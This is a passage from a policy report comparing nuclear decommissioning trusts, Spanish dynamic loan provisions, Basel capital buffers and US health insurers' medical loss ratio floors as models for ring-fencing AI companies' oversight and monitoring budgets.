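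A plant manager who is $4 million short of a profit target therefore cannot take the money from the trust. The manager could still try to delay the next payment into the trust, so the NRC also has to check whether the trust is growing fast enough.

### Reports and shortfalls

Owners report to the NRC at least every two years on how much they have saved, how much they need and what growth they assume. They report yearly when a plant is within five years of closing or its owner is involved in a merger. If a report shows a shortfall, the owner must correct it by the time the next report is due, by paying in more, providing a parent company's guarantee or letting the fund grow.

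Kock (2026), in *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings*, reports that NRC staff found no shortfall in decommissioning funds at any of the 94 operating reactors, whose trusts together held about $84 billion at the end of 2024. According to the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report*, the first reactor at Comanche Peak, in Texas, had $1,099 million against a minimum of $416 million, with 25 years left to run.

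Earlier results were worse. In 1999 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that decommissioning every commercial plant would cost about $30 billion, of which about $14 billion was unfunded (GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1999)). Most plants still had years to collect the rest. The shortfalls of 2009 were more serious. Owners of 27 of the 104 reactors then operating were more than $2.4 billion short in total, partly because financial markets had fallen (GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2012)).

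A trust keeps managers from diverting the money, but the fund can still lose value when markets fall. The company may then have to make up the shortfall during a recession, when it has the least cash to spare. Rising markets have since probably helped the trusts as much as falling markets hurt them. The operating reactors' trusts grew by about a quarter in the two years to the end of 2024.

A finding of "no shortfall" can also depend on decades of investment growth after a plant closes. The fund for the older reactor at Beaver Valley, in Pennsylvania, should hold about $415 million when the reactor closes in 2036, but the owner estimates that decommissioning will cost $921 million. The NRC allows up to 60 years for the work and counts what the fund could earn during that time. At 2% a year above inflation, the most the rule normally lets an owner assume, $415 million would take about 40 years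 to reach $921 million, ignoring the cost of looking after the closed plant in the meantime. Waiting has a practical benefit too, because radioactivity falls as the plant stands, but it leaves the public relying on four decades of investment returns.

Some future costs are backed by a company's promise to pay instead of money set aside. According to the NRC, the trust for Fermi 1, a closed reactor in Michigan, held $3.1 million against remaining costs of $27.5 million. A $35 million guarantee from DTE Energy covers the difference, but only as long as DTE can pay.

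### Whether the minimum is high enough

The formula is based on cost studies from 1978 and 1980. GAO compared it with owners' detailed estimates for 12 reactors. The formula covered only 57% to 76% of the estimated cost at five of them and 84% to 103% at the other seven. The NRC had newer studies by the mid-1990s but did not use them to update the formula.

The minimum also excludes the large costs of storing spent fuel and demolishing buildings that are not radioactive. Short and Toyooka add that some plants have no disposal site within their own regional group of states. These plants could still send most of the waste from their daily operations to Utah or Texas, but they may have to store some of it until they close, and the formula does not include that cost either.

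The NRC describes the formula's minimum as the "bulk" of the money and has never claimed that it covers the full cost. It rejected GAO's advice to specify how much "bulk" means, arguing that the rest of its system covers the difference. Owners must submit a more detailed estimate about five years before a plant closes and a full site-specific estimate within two years after it closes.

That is a fair defence for plants that close on schedule, since five years gives an owner some time to make up the shortfall, but it is weaker for plants that close early. Vogtle 3, a new reactor in Georgia, had saved $39 million of its $549 million minimum by the end of 2024. This is normal for a plant with 37 years to run, but if it closed next year, its owners would have to find most of the money elsewhere.

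### Leaks from the trusts

In 2023 and 2024, NRC inspectors found that four plants, all run by Holtec, had together spent $266,000 of trust money on things unrelated to decommissioning. That is tiny compared with the $11.5 billion that closed reactors' trusts held at the end of 2024.

Nuehring, whose firm reviewed the system for the NRC's inspector general, judged the oversight adequate but found reasons to think inspectors could miss more problems. The inspectors have no financial training. The NRC's financial staff check mainly that each fund is large enough, without reviewing in detail how owners spend it, and they rarely use the spot checks their procedures provide for. Nuehring also compared actual with estimated costs in 62 yearly reports from closed plants. Spending exceeded the estimate in 49, and in 11 of those the owner gave no explanation.

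Money can also remain in a fund after the plan it was meant to pay for changes. In August 2025, Palisades, a closed plant in Michigan, became the first in the country to return from decommissioning to operating status. Its owner had kept withdrawing money from the decommissioning trust after deciding to pursue a restart, and told the NRC that the withdrawals were repayment for earlier decommissioning work. The NRC had no rule requiring an owner in that position to give details of its withdrawals.

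### Who can waive, who holds the cash and who sets the target

| | Florida before the 2022 law | Florida after the 2025 changes | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can skip payments | Owners, by vote | Owners, but generally not for listed structural items | Nobody at the company |
| Who holds the cash | The association | The association | Usually an outside trustee |
| Who sets the target | The association, in its budget | A study that the association commissions | The NRC's formula, or a higher estimate for the site |
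| What can replace cash | Nothing needed after a waiver | Loans and lines of credit | Guarantees, insurance and surety bonds |

The first flaw in Florida's old system was that it let condominium owners vote to waive reserve contributions. The owners were the ones who paid, and any of them could sell before the repair fell due. An AI company might repeat this flaw by letting customers vote on whether to fund an oversight reserve. Customers would probably protect the reserve less well than condominium owners did, because the owners lived in the buildings that needed the repairs. Many of the people an AI system could harm would have no vote.

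Florida now bars condominium associations from waiving their repair reserves but leaves the money under each board's control, so it relies on the board to obey the law. An outside trustee matters more when a company is in trouble, because its lenders and managers will then be looking for any money they can find.

The funding target is the hardest part to transfer to AI companies. The NRC can use a formula based on studies more than 40 years old because dismantling a reactor is still broadly the same job. An AI company's target could be out of date within a year, as the sharp fall in the cost of Anthropic's classifiers shows. Somebody outside the company would have to reset the target often, and would need to understand the technology well enough to tell a cheaper method from a weaker one.

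### What an AI company could save for

Both kinds of fund pay for a predictable physical job that eventually ends, such as replacing a roof or dismantling a closed reactor. Most AI oversight is a running cost that grows with use. The example company from earlier sections spends $10 million a year on oversight, so a $20 million fund would cover two years at today's level. If use doubled in each of the next two years and each check cost the same, oversight would cost $40 million a year and the same fund would cover six months. Everyday monitoring therefore needs a share of current income, because a reserve can only help for a short time.

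Some oversight work resembles a repair. After a serious incident, staff have to preserve the logs, reconstruct what the system did, find other people it may have harmed and fix the fault. This work has a beginning and an end, and a company could estimate its cost in advance, but nobody knows when it will be needed. If an investigation would cost $5 million and the yearly chance of needing one is 1%, a fair insurance premium would be $50,000 a year, while a fund would tie up the whole $5 million, perhaps for decades. However, a fund would let the company start work before logs are lost, without having to argue with an insurer first, so a small one for the first few weeks could be worth having alongside insurance.

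A reserve is better suited to keeping experienced staff through a downturn. Downturns come more often than disasters, and the cost is easy to estimate from the payroll. If the example company spends $6 million a year on reviewers and incident staff, paying them for 18 months would take $9 million. The company could save that in a little over two years by setting aside 1% of its revenue.

Even then, the company would need a duty to keep the staff, since managers could still raise profit by dismissing them and leaving the $9 million in the trust. A nuclear plant's owner must clean up the site whether or not it has saved the money, because the NRC will not end the licence until it does. An AI company's contract with large customers or an insurer could set a minimum number of reviewers, and the trust could pay their wages directly if the company's revenue fell below an agreed level.

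## Spanish banks: provisions built up in good years

In July 2000 Spain's central bank, the Banco de España, began requiring banks to deduct "dynamic provisions" from their profit in good years, to cover loan losses that nobody could yet identify. This lowered reported profit during a boom, which left banks with less to pay out as dividends and bonuses. In bad years the banks drew on the provisions, so new losses reduced their profit less. Unlike the owners of nuclear plants, the banks did not have to put cash in a trust.

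Banks tend to make their worst loans in booms, when borrowers and lenders are both overconfident, but the losses appear only later. According to Saurina's *Loan loss provisions in Spain*, credit was growing fast in Spain in the late 1990s, yet in 1999 its banks had the lowest provisions relative to loans of any OECD country. The central bank had urged them to lend more carefully, without success.

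### The formula

Spanish banks already recorded a "specific" provision when a particular loan went bad. The new rule added a general provision, which from 2005 followed the formula

Gₜ = α (Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁) + β Cₜ − Sₜ

G is the amount a bank adds to its general provisions in year t, or releases from them if the result is negative. C is its total lending at the end of the year, and S is the year's specific provisions. α is the estimated credit loss on a loan in a neutral year, neither boom nor recession. β is the historical average of yearly specific provisions as a share of loans. Because of the first term, a bank sets aside more when its lending grows. The other two terms give the difference between losses in an average year and losses in the current one.

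Banks applied the formula separately to six classes of risk. Trucharte and Saurina's *Spanish Dynamic Provisions* gives α as 0.6% and β as 0.11% for ordinary mortgages, compared with 1.8% and 0.65% for loans to small firms. The accumulated stock could not exceed 125% of α times total lending.

Suppose a bank lends only to small firms and starts with €1,000 million of loans and no general provisions. Lending booms for three years, and then the bank suffers losses. All amounts are in millions of euros.

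| Year | Loans at year-end | Specific provisions | General provisions added or released | Stock | Total charge against profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 2.4 | +9.0 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 2.7 | +10.0 | 19.0 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 3.0 | +11.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 30.4 | −20.0 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 40.0 | −10.0 | 0 | 30.0 |

In year 3, for example, the bank adds 1.8% of €200 million and 0.65% of €1,600 million, minus the €3 million of specific provisions. In year 4 its specific provisions are ten times as large, but the total charge against profit falls. In year 5 the formula would release €32 million, but the bank has only €10 million left in its general provision, so most of the loss is charged against profit. The charges over the five years total €78.5 million with or without the general provision, which changes only their timing.

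As long as the stock of general provisions is neither empty nor at its cap, whatever the bank leaves out of its specific provisions is added to that stock, so the total charge stays the same. A manager therefore cannot raise profit by being slow to admit that a loan has gone bad.

### What the provisions did for borrowers

*Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2017) tested the scheme with Spain's credit register, which covers nearly every business loan in the country. Banks with different kinds of loans had to make different provisions, so the paper could compare how much two banks with different provisions lent to the same firm at the same time. If one bank cut its lending and the other didn't, the firm's own need for credit could not explain the difference.

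Cautious banks might have chosen to build up larger provisions and also behaved differently in the crisis. To deal with this, the researchers also ran their analysis using only the part of each bank's provisions that the formula implied for the loans it had held years earlier.

Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues found that when a bank entered the crisis with general provisions larger by one percentage point of its loans, the firms that borrowed from it received 9 percentage points more credit. Those firms' employment growth was 6 points higher and their chance of survival 1 point higher. One percentage point is a big difference, since general provisions averaged only about 1.25% of loans before the crisis (Peydró, *Macroprudential Policy and Credit Supply*, 2016). The employment estimate looks less secure than the others, because a 2013 draft of the paper put it at 2.7 points, while the draft's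 estimates for credit and survival were close to the final ones.

The provisions had little effect on firms during the boom. Banks that had to set aside more cut their lending, but within three quarters their customers had replaced the credit by borrowing elsewhere. In the crisis, firms could not switch lenders so easily. In 2012, deep in the slump, the government made banks set aside more against property loans. Peydró reports that for each percentage point of extra provisions, firms outside the property business lost at least 4 points of credit.

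### Too small for the crisis

The stock of general provisions peaked at €25.8 billion at the end of 2007 and fell to €3.3 billion over the next five years. The central bank helped banks use it by lowering the required minimum in two steps, from 33% of estimated hidden losses to zero. But banks recorded €188 billion of specific provisions between 2008 and 2012, so the peak stock would have covered only 13.7% of them. Central Banking's *Bank of Spain was one of toughest pre-crisis regulators, report argues* reports that the central bank later judged the provisions too low.

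The formula was based on ordinary past recessions, but Spain was in an exceptionally large boom. *Spanish Boom-Bust and Macroprudential Policy*, by Estrada and Saurina, reports that private debt rose from 103% of GDP in early 1999 to 206% at the end of 2007. They calculate that the European Central Bank's interest rate was on average 3.8 percentage points lower than Spain's economic conditions warranted. General provisions took 15% to 20% of banks' profit before provisions in those years. Even so, loans carrying some risk more than tripled between 2000 and 2007. The provisions may have slowed this growth, but they did not stop it.

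The cap also limited the total provisions banks could build up. Trucharte and Saurina find that Spain's commercial banks were at or near the cap from 2004 to 2007, so they could add to their provisions only as their lending grew.

The provisions were never meant to cover all losses, since banks also hold capital against unexpected ones. Trucharte and Saurina estimate that the provisions cut the state's cost of rescuing the weakest banks by €7 billion. Their estimate assumes the banks would otherwise have paid the money out or lost it, and both researchers worked for the central bank that designed the scheme. According to Baudino, Herrera and Restoy's *The 2008–14 banking crisis in Spain* (2023), the whole crisis cost about €80 billion, and the state paid nearly three-quarters of it. They blame poor governance at the savings banks in particular, and argue that supervisors needed the power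 to change how such banks were run.

### The conflict with accounting rules

In 2005 Spain adopted international accounting standards, under which a bank could record a loss on a loan only after something had happened to cause it, so a provision for the next recession did not qualify. The central bank kept its provisioning scheme by arguing that a bank incurs losses when it lends carelessly, even if nobody can yet identify the borrowers who will default. With a large portfolio of credit cards, for instance, a bank can estimate from experience what share will go unpaid.

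That argument works fairly well for the α term but less well for the comparison with an average year, which smooths profit whether or not the hidden losses have changed. Still, the scheme left less room for manipulation than the old American charges for future maintenance, because every bank used the central bank's values for α and β instead of its managers' forecasts. Banks also had to publish the general provision separately, so investors who disliked the smoothing could remove it from the reported profit.

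According to Banco de España (2017), its countercyclical provisions were in force from 2000 to 2016. In 2018 a new international standard, IFRS 9, replaced the incurred-loss rule. Banks now provide for the defaults they expect over the next 12 months on a healthy loan, and over the loan's remaining life once its risk has risen significantly. They record losses earlier than before, but the charge depends on the current forecast rather than an average over good and bad years, so it can be small in a boom and jump as a recession begins. In June 2020 the EU reduced the effect of these provisions on banks' capital (Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues, 2021, *Bank capital buffers and lending in the euro area during the pandemic*).

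The change does not help an AI company pay for future monitoring, because a bank can record expected losses only on loans it has already made.

### Automatic limits on payouts

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, took a different approach after the financial crisis. Its Basel III rules concern capital, roughly what would be left for shareholders if a bank paid all its debts. Regulators measure capital against the bank's assets, giving riskier assets more weight. A bank must have common equity, the strongest form of capital, equal to at least 4.5% of these risk-weighted assets. The "conservation buffer" adds another 2.5%.

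A bank can keep lending when its capital falls into the buffer, but it must then retain some of its earnings. The Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* sets the shares of earnings that banks must retain.

| Common equity ratio | Share of earnings the bank must keep | Most it can pay out |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% | Nothing |
| Above 5.125%, to 5.75% | 80% | 20% |
| Above 5.75%, to 6.375% | 60% | 40% |
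| Above 6.375%, to 7% | 40% | 60% |
| Above 7% | No requirement | No limit |

Suppose a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has €7.5 billion of common equity and loses €1.5 billion. Its common equity ratio falls to 6%. If it then earns €1 billion, it can pay out a total of at most €400 million in dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses, and must keep the rest to rebuild its capital. This limit applies automatically, so nobody has to decide during a crisis to hold back payouts to shareholders and managers. The Basel Committee introduced the buffer partly because banks kept distributing earnings during the financial crisis, when they needed the money to absorb losses.

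National authorities can raise the buffer by up to another 2.5% of risk-weighted assets when credit is growing too fast, and remove the increase immediately when trouble comes. Spain's general provisions peaked at 1.23% of risk-weighted assets, about half that maximum.

### Why banks kept their buffers in 2020

The pandemic was the first serious test of the buffers. Regulators urged banks to use them and keep lending, but many banks protected them instead. Couaillier and colleagues studied euro area banks whose capital was less than 3 percentage points above the level at which payout limits begin. These banks cut lending to companies by 2.7 percentage points relative to banks with more room. Firms that depended on them borrowed 5.3% less than other firms. *Caution do not cross* puts the difference in borrowing at about 2.5%, and finds that the affected firms reduced their staff by close to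 1% relative to other firms.

American banks behaved similarly. In *The Usability of Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply Shocks at SMEs*, Berrospide, Gupta and Seay found that banks near their buffers reduced loan commitments to small firms by 10 percentage points a year more than other banks did. Many of the firms that lost credit were profitable and had modest debts. The banks were especially likely to cut credit to firms whose credit lines expired at the height of the pandemic. The contracts had set those dates years earlier, so they are unlikely to reflect which firms wanted to borrow less.

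Berrospide and colleagues suggest three reasons for banks' reluctance to use their buffers: investors might take a limit on dividends as a sign of weakness, managers would lose bonuses, and rating agencies might downgrade the bank. In effect, banks treated the top of the buffer as a new minimum. MLex's *‘Some evidence’ that banks are reluctant to use their buffers* reports that total lending in the euro area still met demand, helped by government guarantees, and that the Basel Committee found only "some evidence" of reluctance and thought it too early to change the rules.

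Regulators had more success when they lowered the requirements themselves. Couaillier and colleagues found that lending rose 3.1% at banks that benefited. Spain's provisions had a similar advantage because the formula released them without penalizing the bank that used them.

### Payout limits for an AI company

Both schemes protect lending in bad years by restraining what a bank can do with its profit, and an AI company could borrow an idea from each. Spain's idea is to build up provisions when profits are high, using a formula that managers don't control. An AI company cannot record a provision like this, so it would have to pay cash into a trust instead.

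The Basel idea is to stop payouts before the company cuts the protected function. Lenders often restrict dividends in loan agreements, so a contract could impose this limit without a new law. The example company's insurer could bar bonuses, dividends and buybacks whenever the company monitored less than an agreed share of traffic or caught too few planted test cases. A manager who cut $4 million from oversight to reach a profit target would then risk losing the bonus tied to that target. The limit on bonuses would matter most for a young company that pays no dividends.

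Penalties have to depend on a company's oversight capacity rather than the size of its reserve. Banks in 2020 protected their capital by cutting the lending that the capital was supposed to support. If an AI company faced penalties whenever its reserve ran low, it could similarly dismiss reviewers to keep the reserve full.

The formula is much harder to copy. A bank knows when a borrower stops paying, and the Banco de España could estimate α and β from a register of nearly all loans above €6,000. Even with those records, Spain built up less than a seventh of what its banks turned out to need. When a monitor misses a harmful exchange, often nobody finds out, and a company that checks less will record fewer failures. Companies can plant test cases to measure the share of known attacks that monitors catch, but not how many real attacks occur or how much harm they do. AI companies have no shared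 register of incidents from which a regulator could estimate either figure.

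## American health insurers: a minimum share of revenue for care

Since 2011, American health insurers have had to spend at least 80% of their premiums on medical care and on improving its quality, or refund the shortfall to their customers. For insurance sold to large employers, the minimum is 85%. Congress set these minimums in the Affordable Care Act to limit what insurers could keep for administration, marketing and profit. Setting a minimum doesn't require a forecast of future losses, so this rule would be simpler to copy than Spain's provisions. A similar law could make AI companies spend a fixed share of their revenue or computing power on safety.

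### How the ratio works

To an insurer, a paid claim is a loss, hence the name "medical loss ratio". In outline, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio* defines it as

medical loss ratio = (claims + quality improvement) / (premiums − taxes and fees)

Insurers also adjust their premium figures for transfers between companies with healthier and sicker customers. Small insurers get an allowance, because a few expensive patients can distort their results. Each insurer calculates a separate ratio for each state and type of market, using three years of data.

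Suppose an insurer sells policies to individuals in one state. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Premiums | Taxes and fees | Claims | Quality improvement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 4 | 74 | 1 | 75.0% |
| 2 | 115 | 5 | 84 | 1 | 77.3% |
| 3 | 125 | 5 | 100 | 1 | 84.2% |
| Total | 344 | 14 | 258 | 3 | 79.1% |

The three-year ratio is 0.9 percentage points below the minimum, so the insurer refunds 0.9% of the latest year's premiums after taxes and fees, or $1.08 million. It owes this even though it spent well over 80% in the third year. Claims alone were 75% of premiums, and the adjustments added the other four points.

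Insurers paid $958 million in rebates in 2024 and $1.6 billion in 2025, and they expect to pay about $759 million in 2026, according to *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates* (McGough, Ortaliza and Cox, 2026). Rebates since 2012 totaled $14.4 billion before the 2026 payments. These are small sums for the industry. Mark Farrah Associates, a data firm, calculates that the rebates for 2024, paid in 2025, came to 0.74% of premiums in the individual market and 0.37% in the market for small employers.

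The rule can affect insurers even when rebates are small. An insurer that complies pays no rebates, but the minimum still influences what it spends and charges.

### Meeting the floor by spending more

Insurers below the floor could comply by cutting premiums or by paying out more in claims. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, examined which they did, using insurers' financial reports from 2005 to 2013. They divided insurers by whether their average ratio in the five years before the rule took effect was above or below the floor. Only those below it had to change anything, so if the two groups' claims or premiums diverged in 2011, the rule was a likely reason.

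In the individual market, Cicala and colleagues found that the share of revenue spent on care by insurers below the floor rose by 7.3 percentage points relative to other insurers, nearly closing an average gap of about 8 points. Their claims per customer rose by 6.8% on average, and by more than 11% by the third year. Their premiums fell by an estimated 2.5%, too little to distinguish from no change. The insurers furthest below the floor did cut premiums in 2011, but this effect faded over the next two years. In the employer insurance market, claims rose by about 2%, but this estimate is imprecise.

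Other parts of the Act started at about the same time, including a rule that let people stay on their parents' insurance until they turned 26. New customers in poor health could also have raised claims. But even if the affected insurers had gained 20% more customers, about the highest figure consistent with the data, the new customers would have had to cost 42% more than existing ones to explain the result, and people under 26 usually cost less.

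### Why a percentage floor can reward waste

Suppose an insurer collects $100 in premiums and expects $80 in claims. By spending 50 cents on tougher negotiation with hospitals, it could lower the claims to $79. It would gain 50 cents if there were no floor, but under the floor it must refund the dollar it saved, so it loses the 50 cents it spent.

The floor also limits profit as a share of premiums, but not in dollars. An insurer with $80 of claims can charge $100 and keep $20 for administration and profit. If claims rise to $88 and customers will pay $110, it can keep $22, which is 25 cents more for each extra dollar of claims.

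Regulators have long known of this problem with electricity companies, whose permitted profit often depends on their costs. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Capping health insurers' profit margins* (2019), Cicala called it "kind of incredible" that Congress had adopted a similar rule for insurers. A utility's regulator decides which costs are legitimate, as California's commission does for PG&E, but nobody did this for insurers' claims.

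Some of the extra claims probably came from more generous policies, which left patients with less to pay themselves, rather than from waste. Cicala and colleagues could not separate this effect from higher prices for the same care. Administrative spending fell by about 13% at the affected insurers, which is consistent with their putting less effort into controlling costs. But the researchers had only one year of administrative figures from before the rule, so they treat this result as suggestive.

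### What insurers counted as quality improvement

Companies can also reach a spending floor by relabelling costs. Insurers may count spending on quality improvement, such as helping patients avoid a return to hospital, but the original regulations did not specify which expenses qualified. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2022), federal examiners found that some insurers counted only direct costs, such as the pay of staff who did the work, while others added a share of general overhead, marketing, lobbying and their contractors' profits. CMS's *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2023 Final Rule* (2022), a summary by the agency that enforces the floor, also gives the example of mainframe computers that mainly processed claims.

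The 2022 rule lets insurers count an expense as quality improvement only if it is "directly related" to that work. If an employee spends 40% of their time on quality improvement, the insurer can count 40% of their salary and benefits. The insurer cannot count any of the rent on the employee's office or the licence for their ordinary office software, since it would have paid for these anyway. The department that wrote the rule also listed wall art, company parties and retreats among the excluded costs.

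For a few years, insurers could claim a flat 0.8% of premiums for quality improvement instead of itemising what they spent on it. A federal court struck down this option in 2021. The option had saved paperwork, but an insurer that spent nothing on quality could claim as much as one that spent 0.8%.

Relabelling probably explains little of the rise in ratios after 2011. Spending on quality improvement was only about 1% of premiums, and Cicala and colleagues found that all the permitted adjustments together raised the ratios of insurers that owed rebates by only 2 percentage points more than those of other insurers.

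Strict definitions also have a drawback, because a minimum share protects the spending that counts toward it but puts more pressure on everything else. The current list in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities that improve health care quality* generally excludes fraud prevention, so an insurer has to pay for it from the same 20% as its marketing and profit.

### Paying a clinic in the same group

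Insurers can shift larger sums by recording them as claims. Examiners found that some insurers paid "bonuses" to doctors or hospitals whenever the insurer's ratio fell below a set level, which kept the money from going to customers. Some recipients belonged to the same group as the insurer, and sometimes the bonus went to a parent company that treated no patients. Since 2022, a bonus has counted toward the ratio only if it depends on clear, measurable standards of care.

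An insurer can also reach the minimum less obviously, by paying higher prices to clinics its parent company owns. Suppose an insurer has $100 million of premiums after taxes and fees, $76 million of claims and no other qualifying costs. It is $4 million short of the 80% minimum, so it owes customers that amount. If it pays the clinics an extra $4 million for the same care, its ratio reaches 80% and the corporate group keeps the money.

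The largest American example is UnitedHealth Group, which owns both the insurer UnitedHealthcare and Optum, a health services business with more than 90,000 affiliated doctors. In 2025, Optum Health received $63.6 billion of its $100.5 billion revenue from other parts of the group, according to Brookings' *Mapping vertical integration in US health insurance*. These payments could reflect closer coordination of patients' care as easily as an attempt to avoid the minimum share for care, so the prices Optum Health charges the group matter more than the total.

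*UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers* (Arnold and Fulton, 2025) compares what UnitedHealthcare and rival insurers pay doctors under employer-sponsored and individual insurance. Healthcare Dive reports that UnitedHealthcare paid Optum's doctors 62% more than rivals did, and other doctors 38% more. Relative to rivals' prices, UnitedHealthcare therefore paid Optum's doctors about 17% more than other doctors (1.62/1.38). That gap was 61% where UnitedHealthcare had at least a quarter of the market.

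UnitedHealth told reporters that it pays Optum in line with other providers and that the study "cherry-picks data" (BenefitsPRO, 2025). The study does not establish a motive for the higher payments or show that UnitedHealthcare would have missed the floor without them. Arnold and Fulton suggest that UnitedHealth might instead be trying to weaken rival practices.

A Louisiana lawsuit makes a similar allegation about the group's drug-claims business. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Reports show health insurers skirt medical loss ratio rules* (2025), UnitedHealthcare and the Optum business won a reversal of the initial fines, and the case was still before an appeal court late last year.

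Regulators have trouble settling such disputes because they lack data on who owns which clinics and what the owners and clinics charge each other. The American Institutes for Research (2026) found this problem in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance for older people. The Center for American Progress' *Medical Loss Ratio Reform Can Help Curb Corporate Power* proposes making insurers disclose these prices and capping how much of them counts as spending on care. If an insurer paid its own doctor $250 for a service that Medicare prices at $100, only $100 would count.

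### The case for the floor

Despite these faults, the federal minimum changed insurers' behaviour where earlier state rules had not. Before the Act, 29 states had some version of the ratio, but the median minimum was only 65% and enforcement was weak. In 2010, more than 40% of individual-market customers in states that required at least 75% had insurers that missed the target. Nationally, the share of individual-market customers whose insurer spent less than 80% on claims fell from 52% in 2010 to 30% in 2013.

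Cash rebates help because an insurer that falls short automatically owes money. The amount is public, and the insurer cannot avoid paying by arguing that it had good reasons to spend less. Medicare Advantage adds a stronger penalty, barring a plan from taking new members after three years below 85%. The Center for American Progress counts eight plans that have received this penalty since 2020.

Like PG&E's one-way balancing account, the floor returns unspent money to customers. But the floor is a fixed percentage, which avoids disputes over how much spending the regulator approved.

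The floor also binds competitors. In the earlier example, an AI company that spent nothing on oversight could undercut a careful one by 2.5%. With a common floor of 2.5%, it would have to spend the money or refund it. A promise by the careful company alone would leave its rivals with that advantage. However, the insurance floor exempts employers that pay their staff's medical bills themselves, and their plans cover about two-thirds of people with insurance through work. A floor for AI developers could similarly miss businesses that run openly available models on their own computers.

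### Share of what, what counts and who checks

Any rule setting a minimum percentage for AI companies' oversight spending would have to specify what the percentage is a share of, which spending counts, and who checks it.

Revenue is the easier base to audit, but it can fall in the years when oversight most needs protection. If the example company's revenue dropped by 30%, a 2.5% floor would fall from $10 million to $7 million, even if its agents did as much work as before. Averaging over three years would weaken the floor further. With steady revenue of $400 million, the company could spend $12 million in each of two good years, then halve its budget to $6 million in a bad one and still average 2.5%. Insurers need an average because their claims depend partly on luck, but an AI company chooses its oversight budget, so its floor could apply every year.

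A minimum share of computing power would grow with use, but it would leave out human reviewers. It would also need a defined total to measure against, which OpenAI's 20% pledge lacked. The minimum would go out of date quickly when monitoring becomes cheaper.

The waste would probably be smaller than in health insurance. Claims are most of an insurer's costs, while wasting the entire oversight budget would cost the example company only 2.5% of revenue. The company would also have no reason to inflate the budget above the floor, because the rule would let it keep the other 97.5%. Suppose a new classifier cut the cost of the company's existing checks from $10 million to $7 million. The company would have to spend the other $3 million on more oversight or refund it. Spending it would be useful if the company had neglected testing or incident response, but not if it bought checks that found nothing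 new.

Deciding which spending counts is harder for AI companies than for insurers. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may reduce harm, but it also makes the model easier to sell. A workable start, based on the 2022 rule for insurers, would be to count reviewers' pay in proportion to the time they spend reviewing and exclude costs the company would have had anyway. The cost of chips that both serve customers and run monitors is harder to divide. The definition should cover both live monitoring and research, or a company might cut one to pay for the other.

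Payments between companies in the same group need their own limit. An AI company could rent monitoring chips from a sister company at twice the market price and count the full amount as oversight spending. A regulator could count such payments only up to the market price, which is easier to establish for rented chips than for medical care.

Checking compliance would be the weakest point. A doctor and a patient have their own records of an insurance claim and can confirm that the treatment took place, but records of monitoring are mainly inside the AI company, so an auditor would need its payroll and computing logs. The auditor would also need itemised accounts. Insurers report bonuses only as a total for each state and market, and federal officials admit that this makes improper ones hard to find. Even itemised accounts would show only that the company had paid for monitoring, so the auditor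 would also have to plant test cases to see whether the monitoring works.

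## Public accounts of how AI companies use their computing power

An auditor would need payroll and computing records to enforce a spending floor, but most of these records are private. AI companies that sell shares to the public publish what they spend on research, staff and running their models, and Anthropic has estimated how much of one week's research computing went to safety. None of these figures shows what a company spends on monitoring the systems its customers use.

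### Expense lines

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI developers, had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, used these accounts to work out how the two companies spent their money. It also made a rougher estimate for Anthropic from press reports.

| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
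|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing for inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included with staff | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

None of Epoch AI's categories is for oversight, though the filings themselves may contain more detail. The cost of running a classifier that checks customers' traffic would normally fall under inference, a reviewer's salary under staff, and an outside tester's fee under other costs. A reader would have to split nearly every category to find the oversight budget.

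A company could even stop monitoring without visibly changing these figures. If safeguard classifiers added 1% to the $2.7 billion that Anthropic spent on inference in 2025, they would cost $27 million. That is 0.3% of the company's $9.7 billion in expenses, and less than the rounding in that total.

The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 suggests that the company doesn't routinely keep the records needed for an oversight budget line. In passages quoted in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and says it assesses this capacity "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

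Gan calculates from the same prospectus that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's computing costs in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026. An oversight budget that stayed constant in dollars would have lost three-quarters of its share of this spending, and the published accounts would not have shown the decline.

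In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies committed to monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment and to having independent auditors assess their controls. Gan points out that the accord does not specify how much computing power should go to safety research.

### One week at Anthropic

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which measures how much of its AI research is done by AI systems, how well it oversees AI agents working on its systems, and how it divides its computing power. Days earlier, its chief executive had called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Anthropic included computing power partly because outsiders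 can verify it more easily than most other inputs to AI research.

The measurement of agents is the closest of the three to what a company's customers would call oversight. But it covers agents working inside Anthropic, not the ones customers run. These internal agents can hand tasks to other agents and may come to make important research decisions.

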